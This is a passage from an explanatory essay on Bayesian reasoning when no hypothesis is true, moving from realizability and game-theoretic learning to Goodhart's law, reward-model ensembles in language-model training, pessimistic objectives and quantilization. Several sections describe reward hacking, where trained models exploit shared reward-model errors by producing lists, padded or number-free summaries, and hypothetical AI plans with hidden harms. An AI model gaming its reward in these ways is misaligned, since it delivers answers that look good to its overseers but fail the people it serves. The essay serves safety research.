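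Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite motives lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning as a computer program would see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. They would still have to assume that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

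## What if no hypothesis is true?

Evidence can't correct a prior that gives the truth no weight, and even a broad prior may leave the truth out. Even if the gardener allows every germination rate from 0 to 1, she still assumes that each seed germinates independently, which is false if mould spreads from one seed to the next. Realizability is the assumption that the class of hypotheses includes the true one.

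### A reasoner inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, argues that realizability is doubtful for any reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about. An agent inside its environment can't hold an exact model of every way the environment might be, because an exact model would have to include the agent, and the model of the agent alone would be as big as the agent. AIXI can hold such models only because it is defined to be much larger than any environment it has to learn about.

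The true hypothesis might still be short even if the world is huge. It might be a few laws of physics, for example. Demski and Garrabrant accept that, on some definitions, a small agent could contain the right model of a large world. But to use Bayes' rule, the agent also has to know how probable each hypothesis makes the evidence, and nobody can work out from the laws of physics how many beans will come up. Classical Bayesian theory avoids this problem by assuming that reasoners know all the consequences of their beliefs.

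Sometimes no model can be right. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will look at the map and then build the road differently, so any map will be wrong. Oakes's example of rain that depends on the forecast works the same way.

In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Armstrong suggests making realizability true by definition for hypotheses about values. He would specify a procedure that turns evidence about people into a utility function, and define the right function as whatever the procedure would produce. A large enough class of hypotheses is then sure to contain it. Demski expects a method that doesn't require realizability to be more robust, partly because a practical system may not be able to handle such a large class.

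### Players who have to predict each other

In games, assuming realizability for every player can lead to a contradiction. A player's strategy is a rule for choosing each move based on what has happened so far, and a player who wants to predict the others needs a prior over their strategies. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if every player maximises expected utility and gives some weight to the strategies the others are really using, repeated play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. But it is hard to find a class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players whose priors cover that class.

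Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies that includes the best reply to an opponent from the same class. The game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply is to cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, so it is also in the class. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the class. Adding that reply would change what the players have to predict, so the best reply to the larger class might be missing too.

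John Nachbar proved that the problem has no solution under some natural conditions. One of the games his result covers is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. For such games, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- Simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the moves, give another strategy in the class.
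- For every strategy that randomises, the class has a deterministic one that makes only moves to which the randomising strategy gives at least some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply in the class.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a related obstacle. A player who maximises expected utility randomises only if two moves are worth exactly the same. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, exact ties almost never happen, so nobody randomises. The players then fail either to predict each other or to exploit their predictions.

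Leike and colleagues avoid these results with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which makes both answers acceptable. With this device, they construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the best replies to priors over the class. The class does not meet Nachbar's condition on deterministic strategies.

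Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and supply the missing proof. In matching pennies, Bayesian players who care almost only about the next round end up showing each side about half the time. If the players must also learn the rules of the game, Bayesians can still go wrong because they avoid exploring for fear of irreversible mistakes, but players who use Thompson sampling approach an equilibrium. That equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that two such players might settle on defecting forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

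Meulemans and colleagues extend the approach to agents that also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and reflective oracles again ensure that the true hypothesis has some weight even though the class includes every computable universe. These agents can reach different equilibria from ordinary agents. For example, when two copies of the same agent play a single prisoner's dilemma, each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, so both cooperate.

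These results apply only to idealised reasoners. A program can approximate some reflective oracles more and more closely, but it can never compute how close it has come. The results also assume that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, although they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

### A posterior that never settles

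Suppose a coin is fair, but someone considers only two hypotheses, that its chance of heads is 0.4 and that it is 0.6, and gives them equal weight at the start. Each head multiplies the odds on 0.6 by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so each toss moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by 0.405. Because the coin is fair, the log-odds follow a random walk, and after 10,000 tosses their standard deviation is 0.405 × √10,000, or about 40.

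Odds of 99 to 1 correspond to log-odds of only 4.6, so after 10,000 tosses the person has about a 91% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of the two false hypotheses. Typical odds are hundreds of billions to one. The person will also keep changing their mind forever, although less and less often, because the log-odds follow a kind of random walk that is certain to return to zero again and again. There is an even chance that the odds will never be level between toss 10,000 and toss 20,000.

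A broader prior would solve this problem. If the person had given "fair" a weight of one in a million, it would usually have become more probable than both other hypotheses within about a thousand tosses. But this works only if someone has thought of the true hypothesis.

When both hypotheses are false but one is better than the other, learning which is better also takes longer. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with chances of 0.2 and 0.8, which are also the gardener's two germination rates. If her seeds germinate at a rate of 60%, "sound" is the nearer hypothesis, but the evidence from 50 seeds has about a 10% chance of not favouring it. If the rate were 80%, that chance would be well below 0.01%.

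### Guarantees that need no true hypothesis

The bound on the mixture's log-loss holds even if no hypothesis is true. Its proof works for any hypothesis in the class, so on any series, the mixture's total log-loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with weight w by at most ln(1/w). *Embedded Agency* compares the hypotheses to experts and their weights to trust. Whenever an expert predicts better than the mixture, Bayes' rule increases the trust in that expert, so the mixture starts copying the expert before its extra loss exceeds the bound. The forecasts from Solomonoff's prior therefore compete with those of every computable forecaster, even if the world isn't computable.

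Exponential weighting gives a similar guarantee for decisions. Each expert recommends an action, and the decision-maker follows one expert, chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. She then learns the loss, from 0 to 1, that each recommendation would have led to, and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss). The learning rate, η, determines how strongly each result changes the weights. If the loss is log-loss and η is 1, this update is Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, trace this kind of updating back at least to Vladimir Vovk's work in 1990.

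To derive the guarantee, suppose the weights add up to 1 at the start. An expert with a starting weight of w and a total loss of L ends with a weight of w × e^(−ηL), so the sum of all the weights is at least that much. In a decision with an expected loss of a, the sum shrinks at least to e^(−ηa + η²/8) times its previous size, by a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. If A is the decision-maker's total expected loss over n decisions, then

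w × e^(−ηL) ≤ e^(−ηA + η²n/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

A − L ≤ ln(1/w)/η + ηn/8

A high learning rate makes the second term large, and a low one makes the first term large. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln(1/w)/n), which gives

regret ≤ √(n ln(1/w)/2)

For 10,000 decisions and a weight of 1/1,000, the best learning rate is about 0.074 and the regret is at most 186, or less than 0.02 per decision. With a weight of one in a million, the regret is at most 263. Over 100,000 decisions, the limit for a weight of 1/1,000 is 588. The limit from Hutter's theorem was 533 in the example with an average loss of 0.1, so dropping the assumption that one hypothesis is true raises the limit surprisingly little.

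Like the randomised forecasts that achieve calibration without a prior, this method works on any sequence of outcomes, as long as each outcome doesn't depend on the current random draw. The decision-maker must also find out how much she would have lost by following the advice she ignored, and her choices must not change the problems she faces later, so the guarantee doesn't cover traps. Finally, she must be able to measure her losses, which the gardener can't do when she plants for her absent friend.

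The guarantee also limits only how much more the decision-maker loses than the best expert, so both can do badly. If the best expert loses 0.4 per decision, it loses 4,000 over 10,000 decisions, and a decision-maker who loses 4,186 is still within the guarantee. In the coin example, the mixture stays within ln 2, or about 0.69, of the better hypothesis, but after 10,000 tosses it is about 190 behind someone who always predicts 50%, and the gap keeps growing. Infra-Bayesianism tries to make a true hypothesis easier to find by requiring only that the truth fall within a set of distributions.

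Good forecasts don't ensure that other conclusions are right. *Embedded Agency* lists several things that can fail without realizability, including calibration, estimates of averages, and the identification of causes. Estimates of averages can fail because the possibility of a rare event can change an average substantially while barely affecting forecasting scores. Suppose two hypotheses about storm damage differ only in that one gives a one-in-a-million daily chance of a billion-dollar storm. Over 10,000 days without such a storm, their total log-losses differ by only 0.01, but their estimates of the average daily cost differ by $1,000.

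### Convergence to the nearest hypothesis

The usual reassurance is that a Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false will at least settle on the least false one. In 1966, Robert Berk proved that, for independent observations from a fixed source and under certain regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth. Distance here is Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra log-loss per observation from using the hypothesis instead of the truth. If two hypotheses are equally near, like the two coins, the theorem doesn't determine which will be ahead.

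Grünwald and van Ommen warn that the strongest theorems of this type need much stricter conditions than the corresponding theorems for a class that contains the truth. They demonstrate the danger with linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. In their main experiment, they predict an outcome from up to 50 variables, only four of which matter. The hypotheses assume that the outcome is equally noisy everywhere, but in the simulated data it isn't. For about half of the observations, all the variables and the outcome are exactly zero. The rest have twice the noise variance of a comparison experiment with constant noise, so the average variance is the same in both.

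Ordinary Bayesian regression put most of its weight on hypotheses with far too many variables, even though the extra zeros lie exactly on the correct regression line and the class contains that line. The hypothesis with the right four variables is both the nearest to the truth and the best for predicting the outcome. Averaged over 30 runs, the regression's squared error was about three times the best achievable until about 100 observations, and it overestimated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but took much longer with 100 candidate variables than with 50. In the comparison experiment, it performed very well and the extra variables made no difference.

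The guarantee on log-loss held throughout. A mixture can forecast better than any of its members. For example, an equal mixture of the 0.4 and 0.6 coins gives the correct forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin. In the regression, a mixture of many bad lines could describe the uneven noise better than any single hypothesis, so it had a good log-loss and the bad lines kept their weight. If a single hypothesis in this class has a log-loss close to the best, its squared error is also close to the best, but this isn't always true of mixtures.

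### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen repair the regression with a lower learning rate. Before applying Bayes' rule, they raise the probability of the data under each hypothesis to the power η, the learning rate. If η is 0.5, two observations count as much as one normally would. In the coin example, a rate of 0.1 would reduce the standard deviation of the log-odds after 10,000 tosses from 40 to about 4. The typical odds would then be about 15 to 1 instead of hundreds of billions to 1. But a fixed rate only delays overconfidence, because the log-odds continue to spread with more tosses.

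Their method for choosing the rate, SafeBayes, tries a range of values. For each value, it goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log-loss of predicting each observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier observations. It picks the rate with the lowest total. A posterior that forecasts well only by mixing bad hypotheses scores poorly. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well, while ordinary Bayes fitted the noise.

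In the main experiment, SafeBayes needed about twice as many observations to reach a given accuracy as it did in the comparison experiment with constant noise. This is expected, since half of the observations in the main experiment carried almost no information. When the noise was constant, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

Grünwald and van Ommen tried choosing the learning rate by the usual Bayesian method, which picks the value that makes the data most probable. This failed badly because the method rewards good log-loss.

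Grünwald and Mehta give the repair some theoretical support by proving that posteriors with a suitable learning rate can converge towards the nearest hypothesis even when the class of hypotheses doesn't contain the truth. Any rate below 1 works if the class contains the truth or is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. Otherwise the rate may have to be lower, which slows learning, and the right value depends on the unknown truth.

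It isn't clear how often ordinary Bayesian regression fails like this in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to cause problems, and the effect was smaller when the easy observations were close to zero rather than exactly zero. Still, the experiments show that a prior can give substantial weight to the best available hypothesis and lead to poor predictions for a long time.

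### Which decisions the nearest hypothesis supports

Even if the posterior settles on the nearest hypothesis, acting on that hypothesis may be a mistake. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* studies this problem with unlimited data, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from errors in the model.

Suppose two thermometers in a greenhouse give long-run averages of 18 and 20 degrees. A model in which both are accurate must be wrong. The temperature that comes closest to fitting both readings is 19, which is called the pseudo-true value. If the gardener had no prior opinion about the temperature, and assumed each thermometer had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, her posterior would be centred on 19 with a standard deviation of only 0.07, even though the readings disagree by 14 times as much as she would have expected. Had she assumed smaller errors, she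 would be even more certain of 19. The paper proves that, in the limit as the assumed errors shrink, she makes the same decisions as someone certain of the pseudo-true value, provided that losses are bounded and meet some other mild conditions.

Now suppose she had also allowed a one-in-a-million chance that both errors have a standard deviation of 1. The disagreement between the readings is about 10^42 times more probable on that hypothesis, so it takes almost all of the posterior weight. The standard deviation of her estimate rises to 0.71. A crop that dies below 18.5 degrees looked perfectly safe under her first prior, but she should now give it a 24% chance of dying. The paper proves that, in general, when the data show that the model is wrong, any fixed prior that allows errors of every size will eventually determine the whole posterior, however small the weight with which it is mixed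 in.

Concentration can also fail without such a mixture if the prior on the errors has heavy tails, so that very large errors are not much rarer than large ones. Someone who learns that an error is at least one degree will conclude that it is barely more than one degree if their prior has thin tails, but that it could easily be two or three if the tails are heavy.

The gardener could instead set a firm limit on the errors, but then, strangely, her answer would become more precise the more her thermometers disagreed. Suppose she assumes that the squares of the two errors add up to at most 4. If both thermometers read 19, the temperature could be anywhere from 17.6 to 20.4. If they read 18 and 20, the range narrows to between 18 and 20, because the disagreement alone accounts for at least 2 of the 4 allowed.

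*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* proposes intervals that are centred on the pseudo-true value and widen in proportion to the disagreement. They contain the true value as often as they should, on average, under every prior in the class the paper studies, however large the errors are. The gardener can safely act on 19 degrees if she would make the same choice at every temperature in such an interval. But these priors assume that the errors average zero and are equally likely to point in any direction. If both thermometers hang in the sun, both will read too high, and the difference between their readings won't show the error.

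## What happens when an uncertain objective is optimised hard?

Hypotheses about what a garden's owner wants can share an error, so a garden can score well on all of them and still disappoint the owner. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski worries that a powerful search will find such gardens. If a roughly right objective becomes dangerous when an agent optimises it hard, it isn't clear why an average of several such objectives should be safe, since the average is also only roughly right. The average may be closer to the truth and withstand more optimisation, but Demski expects it to fail about as badly in the end.

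In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) trained agents on averages of this kind in small simulated environments, such as grids for an agent to cross. They drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and used weighted averages of the two as the agent's objective. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward peaked before optimisation reached full strength and then fell. This drop was less likely when the average was close to the true reward function.

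The explanation depends on limits to what the agent can do. While the friend's garden has empty ground, planting more of everything raises both the average and the true score. Once the garden is full, the gardener can raise the average further only by replacing some plants with others, and the replacements may be worse for the friend.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Demski uses a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. It describes four ways in which optimising a proxy can fail to achieve the goal:

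- In regressional failure, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the options with the highest scores tend to be ones that the proxy overrates.
- In extremal failure, the proxy tracks the goal among ordinary options but not among the extreme ones that a strong search reaches.
- In causal failure, the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal, so raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal.
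- In adversarial failure, someone with different aims manipulates the proxy.

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the first with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example of the third, in which informative answers tend to be both long and good. A system that learns to reward length would then get longer answers that are no better.

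Regressional failure causes the optimizer's curse, and Demski's remedy is calibrated learning. If options scored above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates for them and might then prefer options scored at about 0.989. Extremal failure remains a problem. Demski thinks the agent should choose with some randomness to deal with adversarial failure, and does not address causal failure.

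### How a search finds shared errors

Averaging several hypotheses reduces the optimizer's curse if their errors are independent. Suppose the options' true values and each hypothesis's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent picks the option with the highest average score. The table gives the expected true value of its choice and how much the average score overrates it.

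| Hypotheses averaged | True value, best of 1,000 | Overrated by | True value, best of 1,000,000 | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Five, independent errors | 3.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Five, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited number, errors correlated at 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the hypotheses' errors have a correlation of 0.5, half of each error's variance is common to all the hypotheses, and averaging over any number of them can't remove that half. A wider search still finds better options here, although it overrates them more.

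Whether harder optimisation helps depends on very large errors being rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors have heavier tails than the true values, the options with the highest scores can be worse than options with slightly lower ones. Suppose every hypothesis is exactly right about most garden plans, but they all overrate the same one in 10,000 by 10 points. The best of 100 plans then has a true value of about 2.5. The best-looking of 100,000 is almost certainly one of the overrated plans, and its true value is only about 1.5. Taking the median of the hypotheses' scores would solve the problem if each overrated different plans, but neither the median nor the minimum helps with an error they all make.

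### Language models trained on several reward models

The nearest experimental counterpart of a prior over utility functions comes from training language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains how this training works. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that gives each answer a score. The probability that people prefer one answer depends on the difference between the two scores. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. An ensemble is a set of reward models used together.

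Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran an early test with a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained ensembles of five much smaller models on the same set of its preferences, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the data. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the preferences to imitate disagreement between people. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models.

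One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 answers, the large model's score never declined under the minimum or the disagreement penalty, but it did under the mean when the data were noisy. All three improved the final result over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean data and 75% with noisy data.

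Training the language model itself was harder to make safe. The two cautious rules prevented a decline only when Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times larger, which noticeably worsened the results.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*. Using real human preferences, they fine-tuned five reward models from each of five models separately pretrained on general text, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on familiar data. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

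This diversity helped. On one summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the summary chosen by a single reward model above the original language model's on 85.3% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% when five models that differed only in fine-tuning chose the summary together, and 90% when the five had different initial training.

Even the most diverse ensembles rewarded some undesirable changes. After training for helpfulness, about half of the assistant's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length, while models trained for factual accuracy produced shorter summaries that left out numbers. All the reward models gave these changes higher scores, so no way of combining the scores could have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty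 far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Errors that disagreement can't reveal

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) proved that an ensemble's scores alone can't reveal an error that all its hypotheses share. Suppose every hypothesis scores a bed of lilies at 0.9. The bed may be worth 0.9, or it may be worth 0.2 and every hypothesis may overrate it by 0.7. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the ensemble. Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between hypotheses, which averaging already reduces.

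They tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers can be checked exactly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. On 120 test problems, a perfect judge would have picked a correct answer for about 37%. Selecting by the average of all five reward models gave a correct answer for 10%, and selecting by the best single model, chosen in advance on other problems, gave one for 7.5%.

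Averaging five models raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over the typical single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It more clearly reduced how much the chosen answers were overrated. Using the minimum rating or penalising disagreement did not lead to detectably better choices than plain averaging. The language model was very weak (only about 3% of its answers were correct), so larger systems may give different results.

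In another audit, averaging four reward models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would have. That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56 between the four models' errors.

An outside check can be wrong too, and its mistakes look like errors that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab show how to remove this effect using two checks whose errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. But when they compared two other reward models as possible checks, the correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Reliable checks are therefore hardest to find for questions with no exact answer, which include most questions about what people want.

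### What pessimism adds

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the disagreement penalty from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can change the probabilities of the possible rewards but pays a price for moving them away from what the system believes. The system should then value an answer at

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)]

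where r is the uncertain reward, E is the average over the system's beliefs, and β sets the adversary's price. If β is very large, the adversary can do almost nothing and the value is the mean. As β approaches zero, the value approaches the minimum. If the beliefs are normally distributed, the value is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6. The formula gives 0.18 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1. The version with the variance gives 0.28 and −2.6 for the same values of β. Since −2.6 is lower than any model's score, a penalty for disagreement can be more pessimistic than any of the hypotheses justifies.

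Uncertainty doesn't have to lower an answer's value. Hahami and colleagues also derive a formula without an adversary, by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer succeeds and averaging over r. This reverses the signs, so with β at 1 the same answer is worth 0.81, more than its mean. Pessimism is therefore an extra assumption about what could go wrong, and it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. Hahami and colleagues don't test these formulas in training.

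A different approach considers every reward function that fits what is known about the proxy, instead of a handful of trained models. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a known correlation ρ with the proxy in the situations that a trusted policy visits. They prove that changing to a new policy then improves the true reward by at least

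ρE − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E²)

Here E is the gain in the proxy, and each reward is measured in units of its own standard deviation under the trusted policy. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's behaviour differs from the trusted one's, and is at least E².

If ρ is 0.6 and the proxy rises by 1, the true reward is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.6 when χ² is 1, its lowest possible value. This guaranteed rise falls to zero when χ² is about 1.56. If χ² is 5, the true reward could be 1 unit lower than before. So the agent can safely pursue the proxy only while it changes its behaviour little more than the gain requires.

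In five simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, policies trained to maximise this bound had better worst-case results than an earlier method and competitive true rewards. In the language-model task, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly over the trusted policy. Good worst-case scores are partly to be expected, because the method optimises them. The scores also leave out runs that reached situations the trusted policy never visits, where the worst case has no limit. Someone has to choose ρ too, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 in these experiments.

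Starting from a cautious policy may not be enough to prevent damage from hard optimisation. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at three levels of caution, meaning how strongly training kept it close to its original behaviour, then optimised each version against three reward models. They report that total damage, measured by how much more the proxy grew than true accuracy did, was 31 at the lowest level of caution, 43 at the middle level and 146 at the highest.

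This is weak evidence. For most of the training, the proxy had grown less than true accuracy, and the damage measure ignores those periods. In the least cautious run, the difference in growth reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy of zero. The paper's explanation is that caution makes the model's answers less varied, but its measure of variety hardly changed between the three versions, and the proof in its appendix implies the opposite.

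The experiments suggest that pessimism helps with errors on which the reward models disagree. Coste and colleagues found the largest benefits with noisy data, which would tend to give each model its own errors. Pessimism can't help with an error the models share, because they don't disagree about it, so the models must first be made more diverse.

### How far an ensemble is from a posterior

Unlike a posterior over utility functions, an ensemble has no chosen prior, and its members have equal weights whatever the evidence. They mostly share their data and general design, so their disagreement reflects chance differences in training more than rival ideas about what people want, and all of them may be far from the truth. Even the ensemble's spread is a rough estimate. Hahami and colleagues calculate that the variance of five scores has a typical error of about 71%. They add that the usual training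 data record only which answer someone preferred, so a 51% preference looks the same as a 99% one.

Ensembles therefore fail because their prior is narrow. A broad prior would include the hypothesis that people don't want everything as a list, but someone has to think of such hypotheses before the search finds the error. Maxwell suggests that when an unusual plan scores well, the agent should deliberately try to construct a new hypothesis that fits all the evidence and under which the plan would be a disaster. If it found one, it would have a reason to ask before acting. Maxwell concedes that the method fails if such a hypothesis exists and the agent isn't clever enough to find it.

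Demski adds that even a plan that scores better under every plausible hypothesis may deserve less trust if it is unfamiliar, because the scores for such plans are less reliable.

### Quantilization

Another response is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method for this called quantilization. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), motivates the method with the example of an AI system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

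A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans that competent gardeners would draw up. It ranks the plans by its objective and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together have probability q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

To derive the guarantee, let p(a) be the probability of plan a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which the objective misses and which is never negative. The quantilizer chooses a plan in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and any other plan with probability zero. No plan's probability is therefore more than p(a)/q, and adding up over all the plans gives

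expected cost ≤ (1/q) × (expected cost under the trusted distribution)

Suppose one in 10,000 of the gardeners' plans would poison the friend's dog, which counts as a harm of 1, and the rest have no hidden harm. A plan drawn from the trusted distribution then has an expected harm of 0.0001. The table also gives the average score of the chosen plan, assuming scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

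| Fraction kept, q | Average score | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.001 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 |

Each time q becomes ten times smaller, the limit on the harm grows tenfold, but the score improves by less. A maximiser would be certain to choose the poisonous plan if it had the highest score.

The guarantee holds for any objective, even if the prior gives the true utility function no weight. A better prior over values still helps, because it makes the top-scoring plans more likely to be good. Demski likes that greater certainty about the utility function justifies a smaller q, and suspects that any imperfect objective justifies only limited optimisation.

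Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. It can select an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, which is at most n times as likely as drawing it in a single sample. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of a single answer. With 12,500 samples, this guarantee gives little protection against a mistake that the original model makes once in 10,000 answers.

Maxwell doubted that quantilization would keep an agent to familiar plans, because unfamiliar plans far outnumber familiar ones and might make up most of the top 1%. Value is also fragile, so most of the top 1% of all possible arrangements of the Earth's atoms would still be worth very little. Demski replied that the trusted distribution is over actions, not arrangements of atoms, and should rarely produce anything strange. If one trusted plan in 10,000 is strange, at most 1% of the plans in the top 1%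 can be strange. This assumes that the quantilizer's own actions are the main way the world could become unfamiliar, and Demski didn't claim that the assumption was entirely reasonable.

Maxwell also thought it better to avoid having a superintelligent adversary than to plan for one. Demski uses the adversary, which need not exist, to describe a guarantee that holds for every possible hidden cost, including the one an adversary would choose.

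Demski's example of a trusted distribution is a robot sending random commands to its motors. Random commands are fairly safe but achieve almost nothing. If only one trusted plan in a million is useful, q has to be about a millionth before the agent reliably picks a useful one, and the expected harm can then be a million times that of the trusted distribution. This limit on expected harm also grows quickly if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q at 10% and five steps, a harmful sequence can become 100,000 (10^5) times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Quantilizing over complete plans limits the factor to 10, but requires a trusted distribution of complete plans.

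## Is there a true utility function?

Quantilization limits the harm from any hidden cost, but calling something a cost requires a standard of what people want. The usual standard is a true utility function, which would score every possible garden by how much the friend values it. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks why we should think such a function exists and, if it does, why it should be among the agent's hypotheses.

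In the mildest version of this objection, the friend has an exact utility function, but the gardener's hypotheses don't include it. Her loss is still defined, but she gave the truth zero weight. In a stronger version, the friend has no exact scores in mind, and the true utility function is an idealisation based on the scores the friend would settle on after enough information and thought. In the strongest version, there is no fact about which scores the friend would settle on. Nobody can then say how much weight the gardener gave the truth or how much she lost, and Demski finds it unclear how even to ask how well she did.

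Under the mildest version, the loss is still limited. If all the hypotheses' scores are within ε of the true ones, the loss is at most 2ε × (1 − w), which is 2ε when the weight w is zero. The other versions raise doubts about whether true scores exist, and the limit depends on them.

### What a utility function requires

A utility function can represent someone's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both are required because a utility function assigns each option a number. If someone preferred roses to beans, beans to a lawn and a lawn to roses, the number for roses would have to be higher than itself. If they couldn't compare roses and beans, no pair of numbers would be right, because any two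 numbers are either equal or one is higher.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries have a utility function if they meet these two conditions and two more, continuity and independence. Savage's theorem does much the same for preferences over acts. Neither theorem shows that anyone's preferences meet its conditions.

### Choosing and pricing in a casino

Some of the best-known evidence against a true utility function comes from a Las Vegas casino, where the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic ran the experiment in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). Forty-four people gambled their own money, using chips worth 5 to 25 cents. They saw pairs of bets with the same average value, one offering a likely small win and the other an unlikely large one. In one pair, where each bet was worth 7 chips on average, the safer bet had a 10/12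 chance of winning 9 chips and otherwise lost 3, while the riskier bet had a 3/12 chance of winning 91 and otherwise lost 21.

The players first chose a bet from each pair. Later they saw each bet by itself and named the lowest price they would sell it for. A roulette wheel then determined the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least the player's price, the dealer bought the bet at the offered price. Otherwise, the player played it. Under this rule, players do best by naming what the bet is worth to them.

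Among the favourable bets, players chose the safer one in 229 of 484 cases. In 185 of those 229 cases, or 81%, they had put a higher price on the riskier bet by the end of the game. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one in only 10% of cases.

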